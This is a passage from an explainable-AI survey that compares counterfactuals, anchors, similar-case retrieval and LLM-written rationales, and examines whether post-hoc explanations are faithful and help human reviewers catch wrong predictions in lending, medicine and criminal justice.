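Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that the choice among counterfactuals depends on their purpose. An applicant who wants to succeed next time needs to hear about facts that can change, such as work experience, while one who wants to contest the decision needs to hear about facts that should not have counted, such as race, which are mostly unchangeable. An institution that selects which counterfactuals to show can leave out the embarrassing ones. Showing all of them soon becomes impractical because they have to include combinations of features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. For example, a model might reject someone for a combination of race and sex when neither alone would have made the difference. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited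 number of counterfactuals of their own. A loan officer could do the same by changing the one fact in doubt and running the forest again.

Wachter and colleagues also think counterfactuals can help a reviewer check the data. If the payslip shows £45,000 and the file shows £30,000, the officer has found an error and knows that it decided the case. Huang and Grote think this is an inefficient way to find errors. They seem right about errors in general, since an explanation that mentions only income would not lead the officer to a mistyped debt.

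Counterfactuals are less reliable as advice to the applicant. The method changes each feature as if it were independent of the others, but an applicant might raise their income by changing jobs, which would also reset their time in the job. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain.

### Rules that hold the prediction in place

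Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, looked for facts that are enough to keep the prediction the same however the other facts change. They call a rule made of such facts an anchor. One of their models used 400 decision trees to predict whether loans on the website Lending Club would go bad. For one loan, the anchor was a FICO score (an American credit score) of 649 or less. For another, which the model predicted would be repaid, the anchor was a score between 649 and 699 together with a loan of $5,400 to $10,000.

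Two numbers describe a rule A for an input x. Like LIME, the method makes altered copies z of the input and runs the model f on them.

precision(A) = the share of copies satisfying A for which f(z) = f(x)

coverage(A) = the share of all copies that satisfy A

Suppose 200 of 1,000 altered applications have a credit score of 649 or less, and the model predicts a bad loan for 194 of them. The rule then has a coverage of 20% and a precision of 97%. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach a required precision, which they set at 95%. Because they can only estimate precision from samples, they require the rule to reach it with high probability:

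maximise coverage(A), subject to P( precision(A) ≥ 0.95 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the accepted chance of error, 0.05 in their settings. The search proceeds as follows.

1. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to every application.
2. It extends the rule with each of the applicant's facts in turn, which gives a set of candidate rules.
3. It runs the model on altered copies that satisfy each candidate, and draws more copies for the candidates that are hardest to rank.
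4. It keeps the ten most precise candidates and extends them again.
5. Among the rules that reach the required precision, it returns the one with the largest coverage.

In 2018, searching for a rule took between a few seconds and a few minutes for each prediction. *MAnchors* (2025) keeps the same objective and speeds up the search by reusing and transforming earlier rules.

An anchor makes clear when it applies, which a LIME explanation does not. On new loans, the anchors for the 400-tree model had an average precision of 99.3% and applied to 28.4% of cases. A simulated user who applied LIME's weights to every new loan predicted the model's output correctly 79.9% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new cases or say that they did not know. After one explanation of a model that predicts people's income, students with an anchor made a prediction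 for 43% of cases and were always right. Students with a LIME explanation made a prediction for 89% and were right 68% of the time. But after a second explanation of the same model, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME.

The word "precision" could mislead a loan officer. It measures how consistently the model repeats its prediction when the rule holds, and a model can repeat a wrong prediction as consistently as a right one. The rule is more useful for showing which facts made little difference, because it leaves them out. If a credit score of 649 or less is enough for a predicted default, the applicant's new permanent job would almost never have changed the prediction. An officer who thinks the job should count has a specific reason to disagree.

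Anchors work poorly for borderline cases. Ribeiro and colleagues show one for a man to whom a model gave a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. The anchor needed nine of the twelve facts about him, because almost any change would have reversed the prediction. It would apply to hardly anyone else, though a reviewer can tell from its length that the case is close.

### Similar cases

A doctor who is unsure about an image may compare it with earlier images whose diagnosis is known. Software can choose the images by using the model's own internal representation. As a neural network processes an image, it converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding, and images that the network treats alike tend to have similar embeddings. The software computes an embedding for the new image and for every stored one, then retrieves the closest. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

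cos(a, b) = (a · b) / ( ‖a‖ × ‖b‖ )

The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The two-entry embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so their similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more.

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared several similarity measures. Comparing raw inputs retrieves the same cases whichever model made the prediction, so a reviewer learns nothing about the model from them. With cosine similarity, the nearest case belonged to the predicted class 67% of the time when raw inputs were compared and 89% of the time with embeddings from the network's last hidden layer.

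Hanawa and colleagues treat a mismatch between the prediction and the similar example's class as a defect, since "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" makes no sense and may lead users to ignore a good model. But a close case with a different diagnosis may be the most useful one to show a reviewer who is deciding whether to override the prediction.

Some systems deliberately show only examples whose label matches the prediction. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested several kinds of explanation with doctors and the public. For each photograph of a skin condition, they retrieved three training images with the same label as the model's prediction. If the model wrongly predicted melanoma, the reviewer saw three melanomas. The images matched the prediction because they were selected to match, so they were not evidence that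 it was correct. *PCNN* (2023) reports that showing examples from only the predicted class often fools people into accepting wrong decisions when classes look alike, as with species of tern. It proposes showing the nearest image from each of the most probable classes so the reviewer can compare them.

The information the software displays with each case also affects what a reviewer can check. In the loan experiment, participants saw the forest's predictions for the three similar applicants. They could use these to check whether the forest treated similar people alike, but they would have needed repayment records to check whether the predictions were right.

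Similar cases have two other limits, according to *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023). The nearest case may still be very different if the training data contains few cases like the one being explained, and people may not understand why the software considers two cases similar. *CheXtriev* (2026), a retrieval system for chest X-rays, addresses the second problem by mapping how much each anatomical region contributes to the match. It hides one region of the retrieved X-ray at a time and measures how far its cosine similarity to the query falls. A radiologist can then see whether the match depends on the lungs or on an irrelevant region.

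### Rationales written by a language model

A rationale is an explanation in ordinary language. Xu and colleagues produced theirs with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads both images and text, but GPT-4V did not make the diagnoses. A separate classifier did that, and the researchers then sent GPT-4V two things:

- the photograph
- the classifier's diagnosis, whether right or wrong.

GPT-4V was told that the image "is diagnosed as" the given condition and asked to explain the reason to a lay person. It had to use a standard checklist for melanoma, which covers features such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and list only the criteria it was certain of. It received no heat map, no confidence score and nothing from inside the classifier. It was also told to list reasons and add nothing else, so it had no way to disagree with the diagnosis within its instructions.

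A rationale that GPT-4V writes from only a photograph and the classifier's label cannot contain information about how the classifier reached its answer. Two classifiers might both label a photograph as melanoma, one because of the mole's shape and the other because of a ruler beside it. GPT-4V would receive the same photograph and label in both cases, so any difference between its two rationales would be due to chance. A rationale that mentions the mole's shape may happen to describe the first classifier correctly, but GPT-4V would be just as likely to mention the shape for the second.

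The text can still be a convincing case for a label, because a language model has learned what people usually write about melanomas and can find matching features in the image. In one of the trial's cases, the classifier labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that its two halves differed in shape. Xu and colleagues found that the rationales rarely invented signs of disease but often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. Similarly, a language model given a loan application and a decision could cite a low income to support "refuse" or a steady job to support "approve".

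*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes generating a plausible reason for a choice from identifying what produced it. It notes that people also give convincing reasons for choices they never made, when an experimenter has secretly switched the outcome.

How much the supplied label changes the text depends on whether the writing model would have chosen that label anyway. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared rationales that models wrote about persuasive images with and without being given the correct label. The two versions scored about 92% on measures of similarity in meaning, which suggests that the label changes little when a model would have reached it unaided. This gives a reviewer little reassurance when the prediction is wrong, because a capable writing model might have chosen a different label on its own.

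Some systems give the writing model more information. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes Explingo, in which one language model turns SHAP scores into prose and another grades the result for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Such text carries information about the predicting model, but it can be no more faithful to that model than the scores are. In the paper's own experiment, GPT-4o instead made each prediction and explained it in the same reply. A language model's explanation of its own answer raises separate questions about its reasoning.

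A reviewer shown a rationale needs to know what information was given to the model that wrote it. Even a rationale based only on the input and the label can help a doctor check a diagnosis, because it names features to look for in the photograph. The doctor should treat it as an argument for one diagnosis, written without information about how the classifier works.

### What each kind offers a reviewer

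Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, sorts explanations by the question a user might ask. In a meta-analysis, Haag found that the kind of explanation alone had no significant effect on performance. The kinds still differ in what they require and in what a reviewer can check.

| Kind | Question it answers | Access it needs | What a reviewer can check against the case |
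|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | What change would have reversed the prediction? | Inputs and outputs; gradients can speed up the search | Whether the facts it changes are correct in the file and ought to count |
| Anchor | Which facts are enough to keep the prediction the same? | Inputs and outputs, and a way to make altered copies | Whether those facts are correct and justify ignoring the rest |
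| Similar cases | Which past cases does the model treat as alike? | The model's embeddings and a store of labelled cases | Whether the cases resemble this one, and how they turned out |
| Rationale from input and label | What could someone say in favour of this label? | None beyond the predicted label | Whether the features it names are present |

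## Does the explanation describe what the model did?

A post-hoc explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without being faithful, that is, without describing what the model computed. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates this with COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so another model could reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does.

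Zhang and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their reoffending data. They had no access to COMPAS, so they trained a random forest to imitate it and applied LIME to the forest. LIME kept selecting race and age, and they judged that COMPAS probably uses such features. LIME may have described the forest correctly, but the forest could have produced the same answers as COMPAS in a different way.

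An explanation's faithfulness is easy to measure when researchers know how much each feature matters to the model, as they do for a linear model from its coefficients. Nobody knows this for a large forest or neural network, which is why people want explanations of those models. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative test, which is to remove the features an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how much worse it performs. But people often need explanations for models they cannot retrain.

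Common sense doesn't settle whether an explanation describes what the model did. If a heat map highlights the background of a photograph, the map may be wrong, or the network may have used the background. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* that these cases are hard to tell apart. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for warning signs, such as explanations that stay the same when the model changes.

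### Heat maps from scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a heat map depends on what a network has learned, erasing what it learned should change the map. They replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they compared the new heat map with the original.

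In another test, researchers trained networks to memorise shuffled labels for the training images. The networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of those images but did no better than chance on new ones. The researchers then compared these networks' heat maps with those of normally trained networks.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. A combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM also failed.

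The signs of the integrated gradients scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several more layers. The method multiplies by the input, so the input's shape appears in the heat map regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks outlines without using a trained network, and its output looked much like some of the heat maps. The outline of a lung in a heat map therefore gives a radiologist little evidence that the network learned anything about lungs.

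*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later weakened the case against guided backpropagation. It found that the test's results depend on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. It highlighted the right object for trained networks and produced visibly different maps for random ones.

The check is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image model designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes. The maps changed when the weights did, and the paper took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion seems too strong, because a map can depend on the weights and still represent their effect badly, so the check can only rule out poor methods.

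### Methods that contradict one another

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. This participant would have trusted the prediction only if bankruptcy counted towards denial, so the choice of method could have determined whether a reviewer accepted the prediction.

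The researchers turned the interviewees' descriptions into measures. The simplest is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Suppose one method's top three features for a loan application are income, debt and age, and another's are debt, income and credit history. Their feature agreement is 2/3 because the lists share two of three features. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts only features in the same position on both lists, and here it is 0. Other measures also require the shared features to have the same sign.

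Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on German loan applicants, who had 20 features each. For news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words.

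For images, agreement between explanation methods depended on the size of the regions they scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't show that any of them is unfaithful, because they measure different things. In the earlier two-feature example, LIME and SHAP gave income different scores, and both were correct by their own definitions. This is a problem for a reviewer, who usually sees a single list labelled as the reasons for the prediction. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can share a flaw. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more,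 but this changes the model and doesn't show that the shared explanation is right.

Practitioners had no good way to choose between methods. In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and data scientists. In 86% of responses, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared. Galinkin (2022) warns in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that people with an interest in the result can also manipulate explanations.

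### Explanations that change between runs

A single method can also give different explanations when it is run again, as Zhang and colleagues found with LIME on artificial data. They also tried LIME on a text classifier that was about 92% accurate at separating messages about electronics from messages about cryptography. For one message, LIME consistently chose the same relevant words over 100 runs, including "crypto". For another, it chose uninformative words. A reviewer who had seen only the first explanation would have trusted the classifier too much.

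Retraining the model is another source of change. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied what happens when two features carry much the same information, such as an applicant's income and ratio of debt to income. They proved that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- Faithfulness: the ranking reflects the model.
- Stability: the ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
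- Completeness: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

When two features are interchangeable, one training run can produce a model that relies more on income, and another can produce an equally good model that relies more on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking has to differ between the two models, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to rank the two features as tied. Caraker and colleagues checked this proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

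The theorem concerns rankings for a model as a whole, so it doesn't show that the scores for one applicant are wrong while the model stays fixed. A ranking that changes after retraining may be faithful each time, because the models differ. But if a bank retrains its model every few months, the theorem undermines any general claim that income is the most important factor in the bank's lending. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models, which brings reversals below 1%. However, the average describes the group of models, and the bank uses only one of them.

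### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether feature scores can show how a fixed model's output would change if one feature changed a little. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method's scores add up to the model's output minus the background average, which is the local accuracy property of SHAP. With a linear method, if the model's output is a sum of one effect per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect.

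A made-up model with income as its only input shows the problem. The background is two past applicants, who earned €1,000 and €5,000 a month. The table gives the predicted risk of default under two versions of the model.

| Monthly income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| €3,000 (the applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| €3,200 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| €5,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The average over the background is 0.50 for both models, so income scores 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 in both cases. No one can tell from this score which model the bank is using, even though an extra €200 a month would lower the applicant's risk under model A and raise it under model B.

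Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any score and any two kinds of local behaviour. They state the result in terms of a user who must choose between two hypotheses, for example that risk falls or rises with income. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly choosing the second when that is true. Both refer to the least favourable model. For a user who sees only the scores,

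specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, and someone who always chooses the second hypothesis gets 0 and 1. Someone who uses the scores is not guaranteed to do better than such guesses.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, with some of the background outside the range in question. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces, so that a model's behaviour far from the applicant can vary freely while its behaviour nearby stays fixed. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. A random forest's output moves in steps, so it does not strictly meet the condition, but it could still produce every number in the table above.

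To test whether the scores are more reliable on real models than in the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They then checked these predictions by changing the feature and running the network again. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test.

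Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the datasets of tabular data, such as credit records. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. But the image test treated single pixels as features, and a doctor reading a heat map is usually interested in a whole region.

Several methods remain useful despite the theorem. Feature scores describe a linear model correctly, and gradients are reliable for very small changes. Running the model repeatedly also works. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect whether a smooth model is sensitive to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. A loan officer with one specific question, such as the effect of a higher income, needs far fewer runs.

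### Wrong reasons for right advice

Unfaithful explanations matter most if they affect the people who read them. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested a related problem by giving people false explanations for correct advice. The 160 participants sorted photographs of buildings by architectural style (Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian). Each participant classified six buildings alone, then twelve with the support assigned to their group, then six more alone, and finally described each style in their own words.

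The language model GPT-4o wrote the advice and explanations, and the researchers made sure the advice was always right. The wrong explanations justified the correct advice with features of the other styles. A language model graded the written descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of two people.

| Support for the twelve buildings | Accuracy with support | Accuracy alone afterwards | Reasoning score |
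|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who had seen wrong explanations reasoned significantly worse afterwards than people who had seen only advice. They also scored lower on reasoning than the other two groups, but those differences could have been due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues report that wrong explanations damaged people's practical skill as well, but their direct comparisons do not support this. When people later worked alone, those who had seen wrong explanations were not significantly less accurate than any other group.

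While the support was available, participants who received advice made mistakes only by rejecting correct answers. They did so in 14.0% of cases when the explanation was wrong and 7.5% when it was correct, a significant difference. A wrong explanation can therefore lead people to reject a correct prediction (underreliance).

The explanations in this experiment were false about architecture, but an explanation can be false in that way and still be faithful to the model. If a network identified Art Deco buildings by the cars parked outside, a faithful explanation would mention the cars and would teach the reader nothing true about Art Deco. A reviewer who read it would understand the model correctly but could come to share its mistake.

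### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concludes that institutions should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions, even with explanations. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. She wants institutions to instead use inherently interpretable models, whose calculations serve as the explanation.

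Her central argument is that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, the institution could discard the model and use the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the reviewer cannot tell which one. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same argument eight years later and proposes that qualified experts verify the predictions instead of asking for explanations.

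The argument works well against stand-in models such as ProPublica's, but less well against explanations that make a narrow claim. In the invented loan model from earlier, the statement that the bank would have accepted the applicant at an income of €2,600 is exactly true, although it leaves out most of what the model does.

Rudin also complains that explanations leave things out. She shows two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so neither shows why the network would choose its label. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

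Rudin also argues that black boxes make it hard to add outside knowledge. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and many may not know they need to. With a points system, they could see which factors are missing. Rudin reproduces a points system in which a 22-year-old whose only earlier arrest was for breaking a local ordinance gets one point for age and one for the arrest. Two points mean a 73.1% risk of another arrest within three years. A judge who learns that the earlier arrest was a mistake can subtract its point and see that the risk drops to 50.0%.

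Complicated models are also easier to use wrongly. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

The usual answer to all this is that black boxes are more accurate. Rudin calls that a myth for data made up of meaningful facts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, while being able to read the results helped her team find and correct faults in the data. Her main example is a complete model for predicting arrest within two years, which was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida:

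- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of training cases classified wrongly + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule removes at least one error per hundred cases. Finding the best short list of rules is a hard search problem, but CORELS solved this one in under a minute.

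Rudin thinks companies prefer black boxes partly because nobody would pay for a list like this. She suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would make organisations report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This would help the bank in the running example, because loan applications consist of meaningful facts and a points system might come close to the forest's 83%. The bank should know the difference before it accepts the problems of explaining a forest.

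### Images and intermediate concepts

Rudin's case is less settled for images, where she acknowledges that neural networks have brought large gains and that interpretability is much harder to define. A doctor could in principle read a short rule about the brightness of particular pixels, but it would be useless to them.

Concept bottleneck models are one attempt to make image models readable. One part of the network, g, turns an image x into scores for concepts that people have named. Another part, f, predicts the label from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Developers train the model on images that people have annotated with both the concepts and the label.

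A reviewer can then correct an intermediate step. Suppose that such a model scores a mole at 0.9 for asymmetry, 0.4 for an irregular border and 0.2 for uneven colour, and combines them as follows:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.61

The model flags anything above 0.5 as suspicious. A dermatologist who can see that the mole is symmetrical changes the asymmetry score from 0.9 to 0.1, which lowers the total to 0.21 and removes the flag. Unlike a heat map, the concept scores are part of the calculation, so the dermatologist knows that they affected the result. The dermatologist still can't see how the network arrived at 0.9 for asymmetry.

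These models need a lot of labelling. One dataset that Sarkar and colleagues used has 312 attributes for photographs of birds. Restricting the prediction to concepts may also make it less accurate. Sarkar and colleagues compared a concept bottleneck model with their own design, in which the network predicts the label directly and a parallel branch learns the concepts. On animals, the bottleneck model was right 81.6% of the time and their design 85.7%. On birds, the figures were 64.2% and 65.3%. A model that learns its own concepts and predicts from them was right on 58.6% of images from the ImageNet collection, compared with 65.1% for their design.

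The designs differ in other ways too, so the gaps are only a rough guide to the tradeoff. The parallel design also loses the main advantage of a bottleneck, because the prediction does not pass through the concepts. Training encourages the two to agree, but correcting a concept leaves the prediction unchanged, and the concepts may not describe how the model reached it.

### Whether people catch a readable model's mistakes

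Even a perfectly faithful explanation helps only if the reviewer uses it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but both versions made the same predictions for the apartments in the experiment, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

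In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw the prediction and estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow the model more closely than other participants did, although following it would have made them more accurate.

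The last two apartments were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected these mistakes less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to the US average.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself, and two further experiments supported this. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model's, those who saw its coefficients corrected its mistakes better than such participants had in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared.

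The participants were members of the public, and a professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms unprompted. The comparison groups saw no explanation, so the experiments do not show that a black box with a post-hoc explanation would have done better than a readable model. They do give a reason not to assume that a readable model's errors are easy to see. The coefficients described exactly how the model set its prices, but the best clue that a price was wrong was in the description of the apartment.

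## When can an explanation reveal that a prediction is wrong?

Seeing the apartment model's coefficients did not help people notice its worst price predictions. The strongest evidence that explanations can expose mistakes comes from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, in which Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations help people decide what to trust. Most of their tests were about whether to trust a model as a whole. Only one was about whether to trust individual predictions, and it used simulated reviewers.

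### LIME's own experiments

In the test of single predictions, Ribeiro and colleagues used several models to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and assumed that a user would recognise them. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing the marked features from the review changed it. A simulated user saw only the explanation, subtracted the weights of any marked features in it, and distrusted the prediction if the remaining weights favoured the opposite class. The simulated user's judgments were more accurate with LIME than with three other explanation methods, for every model and both sets of reviews.

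The test did not measure whether the predictions were right. A model can classify a review correctly because of a marked word. Distrusting that prediction would count as a success in this test, even though overriding it would introduce a mistake. The result shows that reviewers can use LIME to see what a prediction depends on, provided they already know what to distrust.

In one test, people chose between two models that sorted messages from old internet newsgroups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One model learned from the raw messages, which contain clues unrelated to religion. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers removed many such clues by hand before training the other model. They then tried both models on web pages about the two subjects.

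| Model | Accuracy on other newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse model scored higher on the usual test. But online workers with no expertise in machine learning were generally good at picking the better model when they compared the two models' explanations for a handful of messages. In a further test, workers marked words that the worse model should ignore. After three rounds of a few minutes each, the retrained models did much better on the web pages.

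In the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the model learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and in the other two the model mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky.

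Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might use. After seeing which parts of each photograph LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, but a second look alone probably would not have produced such a large change.

Learning that a model detects snow is a good reason not to install it, but it doesn't show which predictions are wrong. If the ten photographs showed five wolves and five huskies, the model answered "wolf" five times because of snow, and four of those answers were right. A reviewer who overrode all five would correct one mistake and introduce four, leaving five right answers instead of eight. The students could avoid this by looking at the animals, but then they would be classifying the photographs themselves.

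Later studies suggest that the husky test was a favourable case. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) used the same task and found that three kinds of heat map, including Grad-CAM, helped people predict the biased model's answers. On the more varied photographs of ImageNet, none of the heat maps tested helped people understand the model's failures. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) planted misleading clues in training data and concluded that explanations can expose a clue if it is visible and the practitioner knows about it beforehand. In the husky test, the snow was easy to see, and nearly half the students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some methods may detect clues nobody suspected.

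### The break-even condition

A reviewer of single predictions has to catch wrong ones without rejecting too many right ones. Suppose there are two possible answers, so that overriding a wrong prediction always gives the right one. Let a be the share of predictions that are right, h the share of wrong predictions that the reviewer overrides, and f the share of right predictions that the reviewer overrides. After the review,

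accuracy = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × h

The two terms are the right predictions that the reviewer accepts and the wrong ones that the reviewer corrects. The total is higher than a, the model's own accuracy, only if (1 − a) × h is greater than a × f. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

h / f > a / (1 − a)

A model that is right 85% of the time makes 850 right predictions and 150 wrong ones in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who overrides 40% of the wrong predictions corrects 60. If the reviewer also overrides 10% of the right predictions, 85 become wrong, and the total is 850 + 60 − 85 = 825 right decisions, which is fewer than without the review. If the reviewer overrides only 5% of the right predictions, the total is 850 + 60 − 42.5 = 867.5 on average.

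The required ratio rises steeply as models improve. The last column shows how often a reviewer who catches 40% of wrong predictions can override right ones without lowering overall accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | Ratio h/f must exceed | If h is 40%, f must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 26.7% |
| 75% | 3 | 13.3% |
| 85% | 5.7 | 7.1% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

In the used-car experiment described earlier, each question had two possible answers and the advice was right 75% of the time. Overriding the advice would therefore improve accuracy only if participants overrode wrong advice at more than three times the rate they overrode right advice. Those who saw explanations overrode 40% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. Those who saw only the advice overrode 44% and 32%. The ratio was about 1.4 in both groups.

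*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. A general warning that a model makes mistakes may raise both the hit rate (the share of wrong predictions that reviewers flag) and the false-alarm rate (the share of correct predictions that they flag). An explanation must help reviewers tell wrong predictions from correct ones, not just make them more suspicious.

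When there are more than two possible answers, h counts only the overrides that produce the right answer. The required ratio changes when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a model calls certain moles harmless and is right about 95% of them, and missing a melanoma is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Catching one missed melanoma then makes up for ten unnecessary biopsies, so the required ratio falls from 19 to 1.9. For moles that the model calls melanoma, the same difference in harm multiplies the required ratio by ten.

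### Explanations that make checking cheap

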